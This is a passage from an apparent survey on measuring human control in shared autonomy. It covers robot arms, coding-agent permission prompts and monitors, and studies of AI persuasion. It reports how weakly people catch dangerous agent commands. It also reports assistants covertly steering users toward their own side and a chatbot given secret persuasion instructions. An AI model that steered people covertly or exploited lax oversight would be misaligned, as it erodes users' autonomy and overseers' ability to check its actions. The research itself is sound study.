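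For example, suppose the robot considers only ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.75, starts with them equally likely, and moves clearly to the right. If the person still pushes left, the probability that ρ is 0 rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. After a second left push, it is 94%. The right bottle is worth only 1 more than the left. Three steps of disagreement subtract 0.96 and four subtract 1.28, so the robot gains by continuing right only if it expects the person to give in within about three steps.

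The penalty is necessary because the person's pushes don't move the arm. Without it, the robot would always go to the right bottle. Even with the penalty, simulated people who never switched sometimes got the wrong bottle. They had started by pushing straight ahead, and by the time the robot inferred that they would not switch, it was already close to the bottle it preferred.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method with 51 people. Each person chose a bottle, and the experimenters then made the other bottle the robot's better goal. One group worked with a robot that estimated ρ, another with a robot that followed the person's preference, and a third with a robot that always went to its own goal. Every participant did the task three times.

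Of the 16 people who worked with the robot that estimated ρ, 12 guided the arm to the robot's goal at least once, and 9 did so in the last trial. Only 2 of 17 changed goals with the robot that followed their preference. People trusted the robot that estimated ρ more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010). Trust did not differ significantly between the robot that estimated ρ and the one that followed people's preference, but the study could have missed a real difference with groups this small. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports a similar pattern in joint carrying and social navigation, with better performance and comparable trust.

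The participants had little reason to care which of two symmetrically placed bottles came first, so they may have switched more easily than people with a real preference would. The robot's goal was also better only because the experimenters defined it that way. Some people ended up pushing toward the robot's goal, which matters for measurement because a log of their commands in the last trial would show them in full agreement with the robot. Only the choice they made beforehand and the comparison with the obedient robot show that the robot changed their goal.

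### Learning how the assistance behaves

People can also keep their goal and change how they pursue it. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) question the common "stationarity assumption" that people give the same input with assistance as without it.

In their first study, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into moving bubbles. They played for a minute at each of three weights. At α = 1, their keys affected only the machine's guess about which bubble they wanted. People popped more bubbles as α rose, and described different strategies:

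| Strategy (participants out of 24) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled the ball actively | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Steered in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Followed the machine | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressed keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The recorded key presses support these accounts. People's input changed direction less overall with each increase in α. At α = 0.5, many people left the precise movements to the machine. At α = 1, one participant began by aiming as before but "devolved to mashing the arrow keys". The machine still used those key presses to infer the person's goal.

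In the second study, 30 people, most of them students, tried to pick up one of two cups of sweets with a robot arm. The "assistance" pulled the arm toward three false goals around the cups. When the person's and the machine's inputs had equal weight, people succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts. The experimenters then adjusted the difficulty based on each person's results. The 16 people who had succeeded at most once got a slower arm and a machine weight of 0.2, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The five people who had done best got a faster arm and a machine weight of 0.8, and succeeded in 10 of 20.

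At a machine weight of 0.8, a participant's full push cannot cancel a full command from the machine. The successful participants must therefore have relied on changes in the machine's pull as the arm's position or their own input changed. Several described finding a spot above the cup where the arm stayed still and then starting the descent. Aronson and Short had not designed these spots, which arose from the combination of the arm and the assistance.

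The evidence that people improved with practice is weaker. Participants had slightly more successes in the later half of each set of four attempts, by 0.3 in total. But the nine people who repeated the original difficulty went from 18 successes in 36 attempts to 16 in 36. The false goals changed places between the two sets, so some of what people had learned may no longer have applied. The study also had no condition without the misleading assistance, and people can correct a drifting arm by watching it, even if they have not worked out why it drifts.

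### What a log of commands leaves out

Once the person responds to the machine, u and a depend on each other. A log of u then records what the person did with that machine, not what they would have done alone.

Suppose a person wants the arm to move right at 0.4 of full speed and adjusts the stick until it does. With the machine on, α is 0.5.

| Machine's command | Person's push | Arm's speed | Speed if an observer replays the push without the machine |
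|---|---|---|---|
| Machine off | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 (against the person) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 (with the person) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The person gets the speed they want each time, but in the replay they look reckless in the second row and passive in the third. A replacement test that removes the machine therefore needs a live person who can respond to its absence. Simulated pilots who follow the same rule with and without a copilot don't show this response.

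Even with a live person, the timing of the test matters. Someone who has just spent an hour steering in a general direction and leaving the details to the machine may do worse when it is switched off than they did before they used it. Testing them beforehand measures their unaided skill, while switching the assistance off later measures how much they have come to depend on it, at least until they readjust.

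The same dependence affects goal inference. Javdani and colleagues infer the goal from the person's commands alone, but the robot's movement affects those commands. If a person lets go of the stick because the arm is going the right way, they provide no further evidence for that goal. Someone may also push the stick around to learn how the arm responds, and those commands may count as evidence for a goal they don't have.

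## Applying the measures to language assistants and AI agents

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands on a person's computer. The person types a request, the agent works for a while, and the person accepts the result, corrects it or stops the agent. Most parts of the robot's control loop have a counterpart here, but some behave differently.

| In robotics | With an assistant or agent | Does the translation hold? |
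|---|---|---|
| Human command u | An instruction, an edit or an approval | Partly. An instruction can state the goal outright, while an approval only answers yes or no |
| Machine command a | The text or action that the agent proposes | Yes |
| Arbitration | The rule for which actions need permission or review | Partly. The rule lets an action through or blocks it, and never averages |
| Override | Stopping the agent, rejecting a proposal or undoing a change | Partly. Some actions can't be undone |
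| Executed command | The text or action produced | Yes, though one instruction can lead to hundreds of them |
| Goal g | What the person wants the text or program to be | Partly. People often work it out along the way |

The arbitration weight α therefore has no useful counterpart. Rejecting an agent's command also differs from steering against a motor, because it only stops that command from running. To get something else, the person has to write a new instruction or do the work themselves, whereas a driver who turns the wheel against the motor moves the car toward their own choice.

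Systems differ in who applies the permission rule. At the approver level of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user can specify in advance when the agent must ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode since August 2026. In this mode, an automatic check blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

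### One hundred proposed actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. At that rate, a person whose agent proposes 100 commands in an afternoon would approve 97 of them.

The same approval rate could come from a careful person who read every command and rejected the three that would have deleted files, or from a careless person who read nothing and rejected three at random. A longer record may not distinguish them, because the rate depends mainly on how many bad commands the agent proposes. If one command in a thousand is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands and someone who never looks approves 100%.

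Douer and Meyer's causal responsibility score depends on what counts as the machine's output. If an agent asks for permission 100 times and the observer records only that it asked, the output is the same each time and doesn't help predict the person's answers. The person then scores 1, whether or not they were careful.

If the observer records the commands, the score falls close to zero. Suppose the agent is equally likely to propose any of 64 kinds of command, which gives 6 bits of uncertainty, and the careless person rejects 3% of them at random. Knowing the proposed command still leaves 0.19 bits of uncertainty about whether it will run. The total uncertainty about what runs is 0.19 + 0.97 × 6 = 6.01 bits, so the careless person scores 0.19 / 6.01, or about 0.03. The careful person scores 0, because anyone who knows that a command deletes files can predict the rejection. The person whose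 rejections are less predictable gets the higher score, as did the clerk who flipped a coin.

A replacement test can tell the two cases apart if the observer replaces the agent's proposal, swapping a harmless command for a dangerous one and checking whether the person rejects it. Replacing the person's answers with automatic approval would not help, since the immediate effect in both cases is that three more commands run.

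| Measure | Careful person | Careless person |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Causal responsibility score, recording only the requests | 1 | 1 |
| Causal responsibility score, recording the commands | 0 | 0.03 |
| Chance of rejecting a dangerous command swapped in | Close to 100% | 3% |

### Swapping in a dangerous command

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

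Suppose three of the 100 commands were dangerous. If the person in the example were as attentive as these testers, they would miss all three about 64% of the time. They could still have an approval rate of 97% if they rejected three harmless commands instead.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

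The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support a change in its own product. The rate may therefore differ for developers at work, but the test shows that a series of approvals can look ordinary even when the person giving them pays little attention.

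Users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. They may read plans more closely, or the plans may be wrong more often. Only a similar test with swapped plans could distinguish between these explanations.

The 97% also excludes every action that never triggered a permission prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. When the automatic check is used instead, most actions get no human answer to count. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, accepts that the automatic check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

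### How often people step in

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that both delegation and interruption increase with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the person.)

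Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit that interpretation, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. An approval rate would not show the change, because these users give fewer approvals to count.

Only some interruptions are overrides. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). They interrupted in 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone, and in only 5% to change the requirements.

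Counting overrides correctly requires knowing what the person was reacting to. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, counts a message as pushback when the person corrects, rejects, interrupts or redirects the agent because of something it did. It excludes messages that only answer the agent's question or add information the agent could not have had.

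Users object after an agent's turn far more often than they interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in a later message after 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. A language model classified the messages, so the pushback figure depends on its classifications. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine tenths of users' objections.

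The two studies differ on who stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns. The developers they studied were early adopters who worked in public, so the results may not apply to coding agents in general.

Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the individual actions taken by agents that other companies build on its models. It had Claude classify a sample of nearly a million actions. A manual check showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. The estimate was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving every step is less practical.

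### Scales of autonomy and of human agency

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales of agent autonomy that use the same numbers for different things. At level 3 on the scale of Morris and colleagues, the AI is an equal collaborator, while at level 3 on the scale named for the user's role, the agent leads and the user is a consultant. The label "level 3 agent" is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is also named.

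Shao, Zope and colleagues (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025) proposed a scale that starts from the person instead. They asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations how much collaboration with an AI system their tasks would need to be completed effectively. Equal partnership, level H3, was the most common answer in 45.2% of the occupations. Shao and colleagues treat the answers as how much involvement workers want, although they had asked what the tasks would need.

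A later study, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied the scale to 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The levels changed their meaning along the way:

| Level | For tasks, in the 2025 survey | For conversations, in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the task entirely on its own | The AI acts alone |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best | The person gives minimal input |
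| H3 | The two do better together than either alone | The two are equal partners |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed | The person leads and the AI assists |
| H5 | The agent can't work without continuous human involvement | The person has complete control |

The upper levels describe how much the agent depends on the person in the survey, but who leads in the study of conversations. A person who keeps supplying facts the agent needs could be at H5 by the survey's definition without leading.

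The study placed 72% of conversations at H4, where the person leads, and 18.2% at H1 or H2, where the AI is in charge. The AI was most often in charge when the task was to make a routine product. For example, 58.7% of conversations about creating presentations were at H1 or H2. The study covered ordinary chats rather than agent sessions, so the 72% figure does not show how often people lead in agent work.

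The classification has had little testing. Shao and colleagues labelled ten public conversations by hand for each question they put to the classifying model. The model's labels at first matched theirs 56% of the time, and they reworded the questions until all the labels matched on the same conversations. Anthropic, which ran the analysis, warns that its tool is sensitive to wording and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic also found that some questions worked on public conversations but produced misleading categories on its own data.

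### One instruction and thousands of choices

A joystick that sends twenty commands a second sends 6,000 in five minutes, far more than a person sends to a coding agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found around four turns in a typical session. Each message from the person led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, so four messages would lead to some forty actions and nearly 10,000 words. The person never sees most of the choices behind them, such as how to name a variable or handle an error.

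When a person gives an agent only a few instructions, their share of the inputs can fall as those instructions improve. Each message set off about five agent actions in sessions where the person seemed to be a novice at the task, and about twelve in expert sessions. If we count each message and each action as one input, the novice supplies a sixth of the inputs and the expert a thirteenth. But only 15% of novice sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for people of intermediate skill or better. A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may have strengthened the link between them.

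Anthropic also counted decisions, using a model to list the meaningful ones in each session and attribute each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers, makes a similar distinction. It uses "agency" for initiating an intention and "control" for the means of carrying it out.

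Reporting the two percentages separately is better than combining them. With 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the person would make 15 of the 50, or 30%. If the model split the same execution work into 400 smaller decisions, the person's share would drop to 21%, although nobody had behaved differently.

Assigning the goal at random, as in the two-cup task, avoids this problem. Suppose an experimenter asks 100 people to have an agent write a program that lists invoices, and randomly assigns each person a sort order, either by date or by customer. The experimenter can then count the programs that sort as instructed to see whether the people determined the sort order, regardless of how many commands they typed or approved.

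This version is easy to pass because the person can just type the instruction. A harder version would assign a feature that conflicts with what the agent usually does, or one that people tend to leave unstated. The test also covers only the features that the experimenter varies, so it would not show who decided how the program stores passwords.

Such unvaried features can matter a lot. Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code (the code a developer saves to the project's permanent record), compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Differences in project type may explain some of the gap, but presumably few of the developers had asked for the weaknesses.

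### The human share of a text

When a person and an assistant write a text together, researchers can also estimate how much of its information came from the person. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a text. They define

human share = 1 − (surprisal given the person's input) / (surprisal without it)

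If a text has a surprisal of 100 on its own and 40 given the person's input, the human share is 60%. Unlike Douer and Meyer's score, this measure attributes to the machine whatever the person's input doesn't explain. That suits an assistant that works from instructions, because anything the instruction makes predictable counts toward the person's share.

Xie and colleagues had language models produce news articles, abstracts and poems from four levels of human input: a full draft to polish, a summary, a title or just a subject. The score generally fell as the human input decreased. In 95.93% of 1,500 comparisons between two texts, human judges chose the higher-scoring text as the one with more human contribution, though the scores in every pair differed by more than 10 points. In two real conversations with ChatGPT, an editing task scored 92.86% and a creative writing task 16.14%.

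But the difference in grain also affects this measure. Suppose the record already shows that an essay is about a proposed bridge, and the person's instruction only determines whether it argues for or against. If the two sides are equally likely without the instruction, the instruction reduces the essay's surprisal by at most 1 bit. A 500-word essay might have a surprisal of about 1,000 bits, so the person's share would be about 0.1%, even though the opposite instruction would have reversed the argument.

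The score is also easy to inflate. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". A random code is almost impossible to predict unless it appears in the prompt, so each copied code gets nearly full credit. With one model, adding the codes raised the average score from 55% to 75%, higher than the score for a prompt containing the article's key ideas.

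Adding codes to a text can raise its human share substantially because the score weights each part of the text by its surprisal. In an example from Amin and colleagues, someone adds codes with a surprisal of 100 and a human share of 95% to an article with a surprisal of 400 and a human share of 40%. The human share of the whole text rises to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%, though the person has added nothing of substance.

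The result also depends on which prompt is recorded. Another model's articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator was given the full prompt, but 15% when it was given the same prompt without the codes. Even an accurate record may not show where the prompt came from, since the person could have pasted it from another chatbot. If the prompt would count for 60 points if the person wrote it and zero if a machine did, any estimate based on the transcript alone is off by at least 30 points in one of the two cases.

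Other methods track the text or the ideas directly. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) measures how much of the material an AI inserted remains in the final essay or program. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into commits. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the committed code, the figure was 65.0%. As with approval, higher survival could mean better code or less scrutiny. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes each insight in a scientific peer review to the human, the AI or both, so an AI's idea still counts as the AI's after a person has written it up.

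### When the robotics measures work

The measures also apply to assistants when there is a record of what the person put in, an outcome that an observer can check, and a goal that stays the same throughout.

Agents often record more of the human input than robots do, because their logs can contain every message and approval. But a log also has to include where the input came from, as the pasted prompt demonstrates, and it misses anything the person does elsewhere. For instance, Shao, Zhao and colleagues found that people used the AI's output unchanged in 13–21% of conversations, depending on the stakes, but they note that the true share is probably lower because people may edit the text after the chat ends.

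The outcome of coding work is easy to check, because an observer can run the code and see which lines the developer kept. The outcome of a chat is harder to observe. If someone asks for a cover letter, the log ends with a draft and does not show what they sent.

The goal is the hardest of these to hold fixed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine it as they go. Baumann and colleagues classified users as changing their goal in 4.6% of the sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. Most people therefore seem to keep the same broad goal and fill in the details, so a replacement test on the broad goal may still be possible.

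The details are harder to attribute because the answer depends on which instruction we compare them with. Suppose a person asks for a list of invoices, the agent adds a search box, and the person likes it and asks for a better one. The search box is the agent's doing if we compare it with the first instruction, but the agent did what the person wanted if we compare it with the last.

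## Measuring how far an assistant moves a belief

Beliefs can't be observed directly the way a robot arm's movements can, so researchers have to ask people what they think. They either ask the same people before and after the advice or compare people who got the advice with people who did not. Both methods measure how far people's beliefs moved. Some researchers instead study only the assistant's replies and measure how strongly they lean to one side. Replies that lean strongly may not change anyone's belief, and a change in belief does not by itself show that the person lost any control.

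### Weight of advice

Suppose a person who is considering a job in another city guesses that a monthly train pass there costs 100 euros. An assistant says 200, and the person settles on 140. They have covered 40 of the 100 euros between their guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.4:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Solving for the final estimate gives

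final estimate = (1−w) × first estimate + w × advice

This has the form of the blending formula, with the first estimate as u, the advice as a, and w in place of the arbitration weight α. But a designer's rule sets α, whereas the person determines w and the observer can only calculate it afterwards.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, show where such a weight could come from. They assume that the person treats the guess and the advice as two noisy measurements of the same quantity. The precision of a measurement is 1 divided by its variance, so a more reliable number has a higher precision. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives an average with

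w = precision of advice / (precision of own estimate + precision of advice)

If the person's guess has a standard deviation of 20 euros and the advice seems to have a standard deviation of 24.5 euros, the variances are 400 and 600, and w is again 0.4. The same formula applies to two springs on one steering wheel, with stiffness in place of confidence.

As with the springs, the weight depends only on the ratio. Someone who is fairly sure of both numbers and someone who is unsure of both can have the same weight of 0.4. Unlike a motor's stiffness, which is a property of the car, the precision of the advice in this formula is the person's own estimate, and it may have little to do with how good the advice is.

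### How much weight people give

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If two independent estimates are equally good, moving 50% of the way is best, so people generally rely too much on their own.

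An average weight can hide what people do in each case. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely 30% of the time has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. For *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, they therefore had 89 people make many similar judgements about the mix of two colours on a screen, with recommendations from a machine, and analysed each person separately. The most common strategy was to average one's own estimate with the machine's.

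The weight a person gives to advice also does not show whether they listened too much or too little. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, calculated the best possible weight for every trial. Their 89 participants judged which way dots were moving and got advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. People gave better advisers more weight, but they still relied too much on their own judgement and confidence, even when the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were.

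Liu and Sinchaisri compared personal AI, company AI and human experts in a forecasting game with 69 people, held as part of a university course. Participants acted as city managers and made forecasts, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. The advice was labelled as coming from one of the three sources, but the researchers had chosen all the numbers in advance.

| Labelled source | Average weight of advice | Single weight that best fits all rounds |
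|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The company AI has the lowest weight in one column and the highest in the other. The best-fitting weight minimises squared errors, so a round where the advice was 100 units from the person's forecast counts 100 times as much as one where it was 10 units away. The differences between the average weights could all be due to chance. Each source also came with its own forecasting tasks, so the study can't show that people trust one of the three more than the others.

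When both AI sources gave advice at once, the best-fitting weights were 0.37 for the company AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the person's own forecast.

The formula for the weight gives strange results when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 100, advice of 101 and a final estimate of 103, the weight is 3. If the advice is 98 instead, the weight is −1.5. Liu and Sinchaisri therefore left out cases where the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart when they calculated the averages, and counted any remaining weight below 0 as 0 and above 1 as 1. Zonca and colleagues left out cases where the gap was less than 5 degrees. They also discarded final answers that fell outside the range between the two estimates, except those within 10 degrees of it, which they counted as 0 or 1.

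In the forecasting game, these choices changed the averages by at most 0.03. But truncation treats a person who moves away from the advice like one who ignores it, so it can hide advice that backfires.

### Exaggerated advice

An adviser can make up for a low weight of advice by exaggerating, so the weight, like α, is not a share of the outcome. Suppose the assistant's goal is to move the person in the train pass example from their own guess of 100 to 180. If it can predict that they will give advice a weight of 0.4, it can recommend 100 + 80/0.4 = 300. The person then settles on 180, even though their own guess has 60% of the weight.

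This works only if the weight stays the same as the advice becomes more extreme. Love and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people gave less weight to distant advice, one in which they gave more, and one in which distance made no difference.

Liu and Sinchaisri consider an adviser that expects the person to consult a personal AI as well. The adviser's best response is to shift its number in the opposite direction from the personal AI's error. In some rounds of the game, the company AI's advice was as far from the true value as the personal AI's, but on the other side. If the true value was 500 and the personal AI gave 540, the company AI gave 460.

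The average error of the final forecasts was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants would have had no error if they had weighted the two recommendations equally and ignored their own forecasts, but they gave their own forecasts some weight.

### Choosing between two answers

When a question has only two possible answers, there is no distance to divide by. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead counted how often an adviser convinced people and measured how far their confidence moved toward the adviser's answer. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer.

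When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had been right until then convinced them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference. People evidently could not tell from the conversations alone how good the assistant was. For a decision such as whether to take a job, the feedback may come years later or never.

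One experiment compared AI assistants with human advisers, both with feedback. The AI assistants convinced people 83% of the time, and the human advisers did so 65% of the time.

### Whose side the advice takes

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured the pull in an assistant's replies. They used 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and trust in AI, each with two opposing answers. The method has four steps:

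1. The researchers ask the model six times to choose between the two answers. Its usual choice counts as its own side.
2. In new conversations, a simulated user says they are leaning toward one of the answers and asks for help thinking it through. Other conversations do the same for the opposite answer.
3. Two other language models score each reply from −4 to +4. A positive score means that the reply favours the model's own side.
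4. The average of the two scores, one for each leaning, is the model's own influence, m. Half the difference between them is the ask influence, d, which measures how far the reply follows the user.

For example, Claude Sonnet 5's own side was that asking a friend how much rent they pay is acceptable. One reply to a user who agreed scored +1.5, and one to a user who disagreed scored +2.0. For this pair, m is 1.75 and d is (1.5 − 2.0)/2 = −0.25. Both replies favoured asking, and the user's opinion made almost no difference. If the replies had agreed completely with each user, the scores would have been +4 and −4, giving m = 0 and d = 4.

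When neither m nor d is negative, dividing each by 4, the maximum score, gives something close to arbitration weights. A reply's score is m + d if the user agrees with the model and m − d if the user disagrees. So m/4 is the weight on the model's side, d/4 is the weight on the user's, and the remainder is the weight on taking no side.

The table shows average results for the 50 policy questions, in conversations where the user said someone had asked them the question. The last column covers all 220 questions and shows what share of the replies criticising the user's position presented a view as the model's own.

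| Model | Own influence m | Ask influence d | Replies without a verdict | Critical replies that disclosed a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

On these questions, Grok's replies put a weight of 0.38 on the model's side and 0.35 on the user's. Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user, while Sonnet and Muse mostly took no side. All six models followed the user's opinion less when the user faced the decision personally, but their own influence stayed about the same. Their own influence was much greater on moral questions than on policy questions.

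When a user asked for the best argument for one answer, all six models argued for it at nearly full strength regardless of their own side, with an average d of 3.87.

A model with low own influence can still have a position. Muse and Sonnet look almost the same in the table, but when they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%.

High own influence is not necessarily a fault either. Sonnet's replies scored +4 against using a competitor's confidential information, whichever way the user leaned, and few people would want an assistant to change that advice to suit the user.

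Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of cases when the user disagreed with the model's side, and in 16% when the user agreed. Across all six models, 85% of the critical replies presented no view as the model's own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, but the label covers very different replies. When asked whether governments should cancel student debt, Grok answered "No", which makes its side obvious. The steering is harder to notice in Sonnet's reply about rent, which offers to test the user's view and then favours the model's side.

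With the three models whose internal workings they could access, the researchers also ran a kind of replacement test. They found a pattern of internal activity that depended on whether the model agreed with the user, and pushed it in the opposite direction while leaving the user's words unchanged. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, while a random push of the same strength had little effect. When the user asked for an argument for one side, changing the pattern made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model's position influences its advice, at least for Qwen. Muse changed little on the moral questions, and about half of Ministral's replies were garbled at full strength, although a weaker push moved them in the same direction.

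No real users took part in the study, so it does not show how far such advice would move anyone.

### Persuasion compared with a control chat

People can also change their answers because they have reconsidered the question or want to please the researchers. A randomised trial with a control group separates these changes from the effect of the conversation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat by text, and rate it again. People were randomly assigned to talk to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points further people moved toward the persuader's side than those who had the neutral chat.

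| Persuader | Extra movement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

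Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

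These results show how far people's beliefs moved, but we can't calculate a weight of advice from them because the AI argued for a side without naming a number. If we treated full agreement as advice of 100, a 14-point move toward agreement would be a weight of 0.23 for someone who started at 40 and 0.7 for someone who started at 80.

Another experiment tested whether people would also act differently. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

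Most of the movement did not last. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When the donation group made a new decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on it.

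### Eight weeks of passing remarks

A paid conversation about an assigned topic guarantees that the person hears the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot platform, and registered voters in three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

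- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The hidden instructions moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden instructions moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

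This is partly because people rarely heard the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations in the first group, and 40% of that group never came across it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The 0.034 figure averages over everyone in the group, including the 40% who never came across the argument.

To estimate the effect on the people who did hear the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by 0.51, the increase in the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation. The result, about 0.07, is still far below 0.36. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

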